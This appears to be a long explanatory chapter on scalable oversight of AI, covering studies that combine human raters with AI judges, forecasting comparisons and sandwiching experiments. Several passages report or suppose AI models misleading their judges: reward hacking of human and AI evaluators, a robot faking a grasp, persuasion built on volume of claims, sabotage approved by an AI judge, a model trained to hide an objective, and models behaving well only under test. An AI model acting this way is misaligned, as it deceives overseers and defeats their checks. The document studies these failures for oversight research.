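One way to choose is to accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and ask people about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, with verdicts from high-quality human raters as the answer key.

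The AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and reasoned its way to a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and the most common verdict became its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, so 31 out of 50 usable runs would give 62%. Separately, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without the AI's help, giving each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

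The researchers sent a sentence to people if the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The middle row of the table follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | Majority vote of people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, people were right about 200 times and the AI about 169 times. Replacing the AI's verdicts on these sentences with people's therefore gave about 30 more correct verdicts across all 1,918 sentences, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. This worked because people's accuracy was only 11 points lower on the doubtful sentences than on the others, while the AI's was 32 points lower.

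The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant, but it may be somewhat overestimated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

People might do even better on the doubtful sentences with some help from the AI, although the AI is least reliable on these sentences. Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and showed a tenth group none of it. Each group had about 72 people, and all the groups worked during the same period.

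Individuals without help were right on 69.3% of the doubtful sentences. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3%. None of the other eight forms of help significantly improved accuracy.

Separating the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right makes the reason clearer. When it was right, the search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without, not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These raters over-relied on the AI, adopting its mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the gains and losses largely cancelled.

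A busy rater who sees the AI's verdict has a reason to stop checking, but one who sees only quotations still has to compare them with the sentence. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

One version showed raters two opposing arguments, as in a short debate. It didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest version and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides.

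A follow-up collected enough ratings for majority votes. Majorities of people shown the search results and quotations were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and routing reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set. This is two percentage points above routing with unaided people, but some of the difference may come from practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round and the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before.

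A later round makes this explanation more plausible. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing was right on 90.3% and still beat the AI, but the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A supervisor who tests an assistant on beginners could therefore give experienced staff a tool that makes their work worse.

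### Wider tests with smaller gains

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well, because anyone can look up a claim. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) covers a broader set of 1,886 items from nine collections, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long texts, and conversations that might involve deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

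The researchers left out one collection that the model found too easy, used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules, and tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these and the majority vote of people on 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9%, so even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items. With so few items, the study had only about a one in twenty chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

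Routing failed partly because people were no longer better than the model on the items where it had low confidence. On 122 of the items where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. In DeepMind's study, people were more accurate than the model on low-confidence items, so sending those items to them helped, but here it would usually have made the answers worse.

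On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. Yet people could add more on these tasks than on most others. In conversations with an AI that might have a hidden agenda, their majority vote was right on 83.3% of the items, compared with 81.7% for the model. People detected attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. A supervisor could have used this difference if it had a better signal of when to trust people and when to trust the model.

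Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence items. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own. But they gained 17.4 points where the model was right and only a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The improvement came mostly from people adopting the model's correct answers, which a supervisor could have obtained from the model alone.

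The other method was a form of factored cognition. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, and people answered the ones it had low confidence in. This helped with questions that divide naturally, such as factual searches, but not with the deception tasks. There the subtasks left out the important question, much as in Ought's film test. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

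These participants were not experts, and specialists might contribute far more on the science questions. Other AI models might also make different mistakes.

Shi and colleagues repeated the test on tasks closer to AI safety. They adapted both kinds of assistance to reduce over-reliance, for example by showing three candidate answers in random order without the model's confidence. The table shows how often the raters' votes were right.

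| Help from the AI | All items | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of items that people got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that the assistant had cut this share by almost half.

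Some of the losses involved obvious safety risks. The raters' votes identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one collection without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Offering alternatives did little to prevent over-reliance. On a collection of deceptive answers, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. The subtask method was meant to direct people to the uncertain parts, but on questions about different cultures the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change.

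Their routing results were no better. They tried 260 combinations of task, model, type of assistance and measure of confidence. Even with the best routing rule for each combination picked in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

The models' confidence was somewhat informative. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. But that was not enough to identify the answers that people could correct. Confidence routing also fails to send people the items on which a model is confidently wrong.

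Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies and argues for this kind of oversight, so the weak later results come from a supporter. Together, the studies suggest that whether routing helps depends on the task. It can help when people do better than the AI on items where the AI has low confidence. A supervisor would need to check this on similar items with known answers.

### Calling a second person after a disagreement

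A supervisor without a reliable measure of confidence can use disagreement instead. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI model judge an item independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if both people would be right, or if the AI and exactly one of the people would be:

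accuracy = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time. That beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people (78.4%). The first person and the AI disagree on 38% of items, and only those items need a second person, so the rule uses an average of 1.38 people per item, compared with 2.42 for a human majority vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

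Rearranging the formula shows when people are worth including. The rule beats the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds:

*m*/(1 − *m*) < (*h*/(1 − *h*))²

People who are right 70% of the time have 7 to 3 odds of being right. Squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%, so adding these people makes the verdicts more accurate if the AI alone is right less often than that. For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is 69%. If the AI's accuracy is above the limit, adding people makes the verdicts less accurate.

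Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of criminal rearrest. The rule was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. But these comparisons are only with people, and beating the AI is harder. The researchers found no case in their calculations where the rule beats both the AI and the human majority when the errors of people and the AI are highly correlated.

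The rule also can't catch a mistake that the first person shares with the AI, because their agreement ends the process. The first person therefore needs to decide before seeing the AI's verdict. If people tend to copy the verdict, most disagreements will disappear, and a second person will be called much less often.

### AI forecasters against human crowds

Forecasting studies usually compare AI with a crowd of people, which is harder to beat than a few online raters. In an early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of 12 AI models with that of the 925 human participants in a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Across 31 yes-or-no questions, the two medians did not differ significantly in accuracy.

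They also showed the human median to two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose forecasts then became 17–28% more accurate. But averaging the human and AI forecasts gave more accurate results than the models' revised forecasts did. The models in this study are now several generations old.

Douven compared newer models with a stronger forecaster, a prediction market whose traders can keep updating their bets. He asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, questions from Manifold, a market that uses play money. To avoid giving the traders newer information than a model had, he used the market's price on the date the model's training data ended. Every model had a worse Brier score than the market at that date, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. On 208 questions, the average of the models scored 0.266, and the market scored 0.132 at the latest of these dates.

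According to Douven, the results differed because the tournament crowd resembled his models: each participant made a separate forecast without having to respond to anyone else. Traders who react to each other's bets can combine what they know.

His test also shows that AI forecasters can easily appear better than they are, because the outcomes of past questions may be in their training data. On the full set of 208 questions, the average of the five small models scored 35.8% worse than the average of the ten larger ones. On 94 questions whose outcomes could not have been in any model's training data, the gap was only 8.9%. Most of the larger models' apparent advantage may therefore have come from outcomes in their training data.

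In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small AI models discuss who would win each of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup. They recorded the models' forecasts before the games, so the models could not have seen the results. They also recorded prices from Polymarket, where traders bet real money. The pooled forecasts from the models' discuss ​groups did not differ significantly in accuracy from the market's, although the models had no web access and their training data ended before the tournament draw.

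This is an impressive result for small models, but 44 events are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the market. Football may also be easier for these models to forecast, since much of what matters about the stronger national teams changes slowly, whereas many of Douven's questions depended on recent news that his models could not look up.

None of these three studies compared AI with superforecasters. The 2026 studies tested models without access to current news, so their results probably understate what an AI forecaster with that access can do. Douven cites a 2024 system that searched the web and was nearly as accurate as a human crowd.

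### Pooling models that make similar mistakes

Copies of an AI model are cheap, so a supervisor could easily assemble thousands, but the more their errors overlap, the less each extra copy helps. If models' errors correlate at 0.6, as Sonnet's and Gemini's did, the formula for correlated judges implies that a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent models.

Douven found that a simple average of all 15 models scored 0.313 on the 94 questions that none of them could have seen resolved, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. When he weighted the models using weights fitted on earlier questions, the average scored 0.241 on the same 94, better than any single model.

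The weights were largely unrelated to the models' accuracy. They tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the other models' errors, with a correlation of 0.48, although with only 15 models this could be due to chance. Nine models had negative weights, so the pooled probability fell when their probabilities rose. Douven concludes that learned pooling exploits differences between the models' mistakes and does not simply pick the best models.

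However, 0.241 is only slightly better than always answering 50%, and some of the gain probably came from cautious forecasts. Douven found that a simple formula, based on the difference between just two models' forecasts, did almost as well as the full set of weights. That formula can never produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the large penalties for confident mistakes. Caution doesn't explain all of the gain, because the weighted pool was also better than the simple average at ranking events that happened above events that did not. The simple average did no better than chance at this.

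Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that conversation can also help AI models. They put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in an online chat, where they exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models made football forecasts, estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged 100 research papers and looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. On all four tasks, a group's agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' first answers.

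The sabotage task is the closest to AI supervision. The agreed ratings were more accurate than the independent ones for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage. The ratings for 25 harmless records stayed low, so there was no obvious increase in false alarms, as there would be if the group had just become more suspicious of everything.

Discussion among three copies of one model brought no measurable benefit on either the jars or the research papers. For the jars, the researchers found moderate evidence that discussion had no effect. In iterated amplification, the helpers are also copies of one model. They can still save time by working on different sub-questions, but having them discuss the same question may add little.

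The mixed groups didn't always beat their best member. Working alone, Gemini was significantly more accurate than the groups on the jars and the football, and Claude was on the papers. A supervisor with no record of results on a task could not have known which of the three models to choose, so a mixed group is a reasonable precaution. But where past answers can be scored, picking the best model may work better, as picking the best human forecasters often does.

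### What people may still supply

If AI judges keep improving and people add less and less accuracy, a developer has a reason to remove the people. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently beats teams of people and AI, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. They still expect human oversight to remain important, though some of their reasons depend more on accuracy than others do.

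One argument for keeping people in the group is that they may continue to have different weaknesses from AI, even if they have more of them. A system that learns to exploit an AI judge's blind spot would still have to fool a person. The studies support the premise, since a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with another model's. But the studies also show that this advantage shrinks quickly when people see the AI's answers first.

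Their argument from values does not depend on people being skilled judges of fact. When the question is what people want, their preferences define the right answer, and an AI can only predict it. Its predictions may become very good in familiar situations, but Jain and colleagues doubt they will be reliable in completely new ones unless somebody asks people. This gives people a permanent role in deciding what an AI system should aim for, though it does not help them find a hidden flaw in a piece of code.

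Their last argument concerns trust. An AI judge might one day sabotage the process, and average accuracy would not reveal this. Suppose an AI judge reviews 10,000 plans and deliberately approves ten that contain sabotage. If human reviewers flag 40% of the sabotaged plans and 5% of the sound ones, they will flag four sabotaged plans and about 500 sound ones. Letting the reviewers overrule the AI would make the verdicts much less accurate. But if each flag leads to a closer investigation, about 500 investigations would uncover four sabotaged plans that the AI had approved.

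For this purpose, people's independence from the AI matters more than their accuracy. That complicates the case for showing them evidence. DeepMind's fact-checker was not trying to mislead when it selected quotations, but a dishonest assistant could choose genuine quotations that point to the wrong answer, as the malicious experts did in Ought's experiments.

Shi and colleagues conclude that assistance must make an AI's errors easier to detect without discouraging people from correcting them. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice, and having AI produce evidence or tests that people can check. They also want researchers to try these methods on the AI's high-confidence errors, which confidence routing would never send to a person.

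## Where success at forecasting does not carry over to the oversight of AI

Forecasting tournaments asked about world events, most of which resolved within months. Conditions are different when people supervise AI. Some differences only make a method that works for forecasting less convenient, while others could make it misleading.

### Questions that no event settles

If a city builds the transit system that an AI model recommends, nobody learns how the rejected design would have performed. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) calls tasks like this "fuzzy" because, unlike Go, they have no win or loss that a program can compute. Her main example is health advice.

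A supervisor who never learns the outcomes can still benefit from plain averaging, which needs no record of past accuracy. But the tournament's larger gains came from selection, weighting and extremizing, which all relied on answers scored against known outcomes.

A supervisor could select judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers and hope that their skill carries over to questions that can't be scored. Suppose accuracy follows a normal distribution and the supervisor keeps the top 2% of judges. These judges average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the scored questions. If accuracy on the scored questions has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy on the unscored ones, they average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the unscored questions, which is still a large advantage. With a correlation of 0.2, the advantage falls to about 0.5 standard deviations. Tournaments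 could not measure this correlation because they include only questions that resolve.

The loss of feedback may make it harder to identify good judges, more than it hinders training them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered 100 difficult questions with help from an AI model and were told the right answer after each one. Their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first half and the second. The questions covered many subjects, so learning one answer helped little with the next question, and the same is probably true of much oversight.

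The best response to the lack of outcomes is to settle a random sample of questions with as much effort as they require, as the trusted-judge method does. This makes it possible to score participants and select the best ones again, although it treats the judge's mistakes as correct answers. The lack of outcomes therefore considerably weakens the case for elite panels but hardly affects the case for averaging.

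### Answers selected because judges liked them

Training an AI on human judgements favours whatever answers the judges approve, and the answer with the highest score tends to be one that they have overrated. Forecasters predict events, such as the fall of a government, that are not selected to exploit their mistakes.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers to a question and developers keep the one that a panel scores highest. The answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score also contains a shared error with variance 1, which every judge makes about that answer, and a private error with variance 4, which differs from judge to judge. If *n* judges average their scores, the variance of the result is

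*V* = 1 + 1 + 4/*n*

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is 3.24 × √*V*. True quality supplies 1 of the *V* units of variance. With normal distributions, it supplies the same fraction of the expected winning score:

expected true quality of the winner = 3.24 × √*V* / *V* = 3.24 / √*V*

| Judges | Variance of scores | Winning score | Its true quality | Overestimate |
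|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.94 | 1.32 | 6.62 |
| 25 | 2.16 | 4.76 | 2.21 | 2.56 |
| No limit | 2 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

A panel of 25 judges chooses a much better answer than a single judge does, and overrates it by far less. Adding judges beyond 25 makes almost no difference, and even with an unlimited panel, half of the winning score is error. A judge who made no errors would have found an answer worth 3.24.

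If developers picked an answer at random instead, the expected overestimate would be zero no matter how many judges there were. Forecasting resembles that case, because nobody selects world events for how well they fool the panel.

Searching through more answers increases the overestimate, but it also improves the chosen answer. With a million answers and unlimited judges, the winner's true quality and the overestimate both rise to about 3.44. A system that learns to exploit the judges' shared error does worse than this random search. Suppose it learns what impresses the panel, so that the variance of the shared error across its answers rises from 1 to 4 while the variance of their quality stays the same. When an unlimited panel picks the best of 1,000 such answers, the winning score that developers see rises from 4.58 to 7.25, but the winning answer's true quality falls from 2.29 to 1.45.

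A supervisor could keep a second panel whose verdicts are never used in training. If the error its members share is unrelated to the first panel's, the second panel will score the original winner at 2.29 on average, and the gap between the two panels' scores will reveal the problem. If the two shared errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second panel will score that answer at 4.12 and the gap will reveal little. The second panel therefore needs to differ from the first in background or in what it can see.

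Better evidence can also remove a shared error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 case in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot and chose the ones that came closer to grasping an object. The system learned to put the robot's claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More judges watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

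### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a language model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People judged each model's work from before and after training, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. Those who judged programs were students with experience in the programming language, and they could run the code.

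| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward designed for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not putting in less effort. Because the trained model's programs were harder to read, judges relied more on running a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all.

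These results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report two problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The automated judge that supplied the reward for the story questions never received the story. The model in training received a version so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead.

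Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the judge the relevant text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although about a third of the programming prompts were also missing their endings.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training in which the judge can see the relevant facts. But the faulty set-up resembles the oversight that most worries safety researchers, in which judges lack the facts they need and can reward only what sounds convincing.

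A newer experiment shows a similar failure with an AI evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when the evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy improved at first, but after much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Supplying known answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

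That remedy is the most promising response to the pressure on judges. It also partly makes up for the lack of outcomes, since a few questions with known answers may protect the verdicts on many others. It might fail if a system can tell which questions have known answers, because the system could then answer those honestly and exploit the judge on the rest.

### Judges who talk to the AI

An AI system that converses with its judges can respond to their doubts as they arise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the persuasiveness of almost 19,000 such conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

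AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them received about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

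The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied correlated only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

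The effect extended to money in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

These experiments do not directly measure how often a supervisor would approve wrong work. There is no correct level of support for a policy, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody argued the other side. The participants were also not asked to find errors. The experiments do show that AI systems can persuade skilfully and that listeners' suspicion does little to protect them against false claims.

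A supervisor has defences that these participants lacked, and can limit the length and speed of the AI's messages, insist on sources and bring in an opponent to argue against it. Delay may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A supervisor could therefore revisit an important verdict after a break, although nobody can wait months for each judgement used in training.

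This pressure on the judges weakens the inference from forecasting to AI oversight more than any other difference does. A panel that judges ordinary answers accurately may misjudge the answers that training has selected because the panel approves of them.

### Rare errors that averages hide

Tournaments rank forecasters by their average score over many questions, so one bad miss among hundreds hardly changes that average. In oversight, a single bad approval could matter more than everything else the panel did, for example if it let an AI agent delete a hospital's records.

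Ordinary tests are too small to rule out such failures. Suppose a panel reviews 199 dangerous plans, the same as the number of questions in the tournament's first two years, and catches them all. At 95% confidence, it could still be missing up to 1.5% of such plans. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to catch about 3,000 in a row.

An average also counts false approvals and false rejections equally. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that false approvals do more harm in training because they reward failed attempts and so reinforce the wrong behaviour, while false rejections mostly slow learning down. Suppose half of a system's attempts succeed. One judge approves every success and 20% of the failures. Another rejects every failure and 20% of the successes. Both judges are right 90%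 of the time, but one in six of the attempts the lenient judge approves is a failure, while the strict judge approves no failures.

Averages can also hide large changes on some kinds of task. When Shi and colleagues gave raters candidate answers from an AI model, overall accuracy fell by less than one point. But accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, and fell by 26.3 points on one collection of factual questions.

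A supervisor can combine reviewers' judgements by a rule other than majority vote. Suppose five reviewers each flag 40% of sabotaged plans and 5% of sound ones, and err independently. A majority vote would catch only 32% of the sabotaged plans, fewer than a single reviewer would. If one flag is enough to trigger an investigation, the panel catches 92% of them, but 23% of the sound plans are investigated too. Forecasting has no equivalent of this rule, because a forecast that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same amount.

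Good average scores are therefore weak evidence that a panel would stop rare disasters. But the same forecasters could still be useful under a rule designed to prevent such disasters, as long as they do not all overlook the same faults.

### Reasoning that no member can follow

Much of the value of a forecasting crowd comes from pooling facts that are scattered among its members. One person has read about a prime minister's health, and another knows that a coalition partner is short of money. If an AI system presents a proof with 200 steps and nobody on the panel understands step 90, the panel has no knowledge about that step to pool. Averaging the members' guesses would measure more precisely what people guess, but it would not establish whether the step is correct.

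Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues learned to trust the model's statements of fact and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. That was sensible with a model from 2022. Current models reason far better, so a judge who dismissed every long argument would now reject much more correct work, though accepting them all would mean no longer supervising the model.

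People may be able to rule out wrong answers even when they cannot confirm the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this idea with the example of medical specialists. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the cause is not heart disease, and an oncologist may be sure that it is not cancer. Developers can use these partial judgements to estimate a model's accuracy and to train it.

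Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and four specialists each rule out a different one. If each specialist is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the remaining diagnosis is right at least 81% of the time. This depends on the list of diagnoses being complete. There is no complete list of possible flaws in a long plan for securing a computer network, so even after reviewers rule out one objection after another, the plan could still have a flaw that nobody can locate.

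How far success at forecasting carries over to oversight depends on the task. Checking whether an AI system's report matches its sources is close to what forecasting crowds do well. But when no panel member can follow the research, success at forecasting is almost no evidence that the panel can oversee it, and the experiments on dividing questions have not yet provided the missing evidence.

### Models that imitate the panel

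No tournament trained a model to replace its forecasters. This matters for AI oversight because a live panel is far too slow to judge each of the millions of answers that training may produce.

Small losses in imitation can decide whether iterated amplification works. Suppose that amplification makes the judge 10% better in each round by some measure, and distillation, the imitation step, then loses 5%. After ten rounds, the model is 55% better than at the start. If distillation loses 10% instead, the model ends up about 10% worse.

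Developers already imitate human judges with some success. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues replaced human verdicts during training with an automatic rule, which approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. But a model could satisfy this rule with a wrong program. An imitation that matches the judges on ordinary work may disagree with them, or approve wrong answers, once training rewards whatever it approves.

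Tournaments therefore do not test the distillation step, and measuring how well an imitating model agrees with its judges on ordinary answers would not test it adequately either.

### Where oversight is easier than forecasting

Supervisors have some advantages over forecasters. They can often check an AI system's answer as soon as it arrives, with less effort than it would take to produce one, whereas forecasters must wait for the outcome. Participants in the 2022 experiment had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15–30 minutes to read. One found it most reliable to ask the model for an answer, then for a supporting quotation, and look the quotation up in the story. Others searched the story for distinctive words from the model's reply, such as "radium gun".

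AI helpers, unlike superforecasters, can also be copied. A supervisor who finds one model that is good at spotting errors in code can run a thousand copies, each on a different part of a program. But copies repeat each other's mistakes, and even different models can share many of them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that inexpensive AI judges repeat more than 85% of the most confident errors of another type of judging model.

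A supervisor can also ask an AI system the same question many times, and unlike a human witness, the system can start again with no memory of the earlier conversation. Participants in the 2022 experiment restarted the model about twice per exam question. Some turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question to see whether the replies were consistent. Xu and colleagues automated a similar check by collecting 20 responses to every item and taking the most common answer.

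Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a good way to expose guesses. If a model has not learned a date and picks at random from ten plausible ones, the chance that it gives the same date five times in a row is one in 10,000. But repetition cannot expose a falsehood that the model learned in training, since the model will repeat it every time. If developers also reward consistency, they may train a model to repeat the same wrong answers.

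### Experiments in which experts hold the answers

A better test of oversight would use judges who know less than the AI model, and would hide the right answers from them until the end. Cotra proposed such a design and called it "sandwiching", because the model is more capable than non-experts at some task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without any advice or data from the experts. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts check the result.

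For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They must decide for themselves when to trust the model, as a supervisor of more advanced systems would. With help from experts, researchers can find mistakes that would otherwise be found only after the model was in use.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and one about stories that participants had too little time to read. Four people worked on each set, with and without an AI model. The votes in the table give more weight to confident answers.

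| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Voting improved the results further, especially on the stories, where it added nine points when people had the model and almost nothing when they didn't. Presumably each person had drawn different evidence from the model, which the group could then pool.

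The groups were also overconfident. Votes with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they had no way to check them.

The researchers originally recruited five people for each set. They excluded one from each because that person did far better than the rest without help, scoring 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. But each excluded person, working alone, scored higher than the other four did with the model and a vote. The comparison is loose because the two conditions used different questions and the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. Still, it suggests that finding one very good judge can help more than an elaborate procedure.

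This version left out several of the hardest parts of oversight. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. An answer key replaced the experts. Nobody trained the model on the participants' verdicts, so the experiment tested neither distillation nor the pressure that training puts on judges. The model was also much weaker than current ones. Later work on collaboration between people and AI has found that its benefits depend heavily on the task, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

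More recent experiments restore some of these parts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) replaces multiple-choice questions with an open-ended task, in which a user without software expertise guides a model as it writes the requirements for a program. The user cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result. The experiment measures success by how close the outcome comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

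*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that tested whether people could detect a model's hidden objective. Four human teams investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in the automated judges that guide training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Because the developers knew the objective, they could tell whether a team had found it. The 2025 release lets other researchers try their own methods on a similar model. Forecasting poses no comparable difficulty, since events do not deliberately conceal their causes from forecasters.

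A fuller experiment would combine these elements. Non-experts would judge a model's work, and developers would train the model on their verdicts for several rounds. The experimenters would plant rare, serious faults in some of the work. Experts would see the results only at the end, and would report how many of the planted faults the non-experts had approved and how accurate the non-experts were on average. One arm would use a panel, and another would give a single carefully chosen person the same total working time. If approval rose in both arms but only the panel's model produced better work, that would be direct evidence for amplification.

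Even this could miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Cotra accepts that her proposal does not address this problem directly. She expects milder versions of it to appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them safely. She also argues that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures that sandwiching is better suited to finding.

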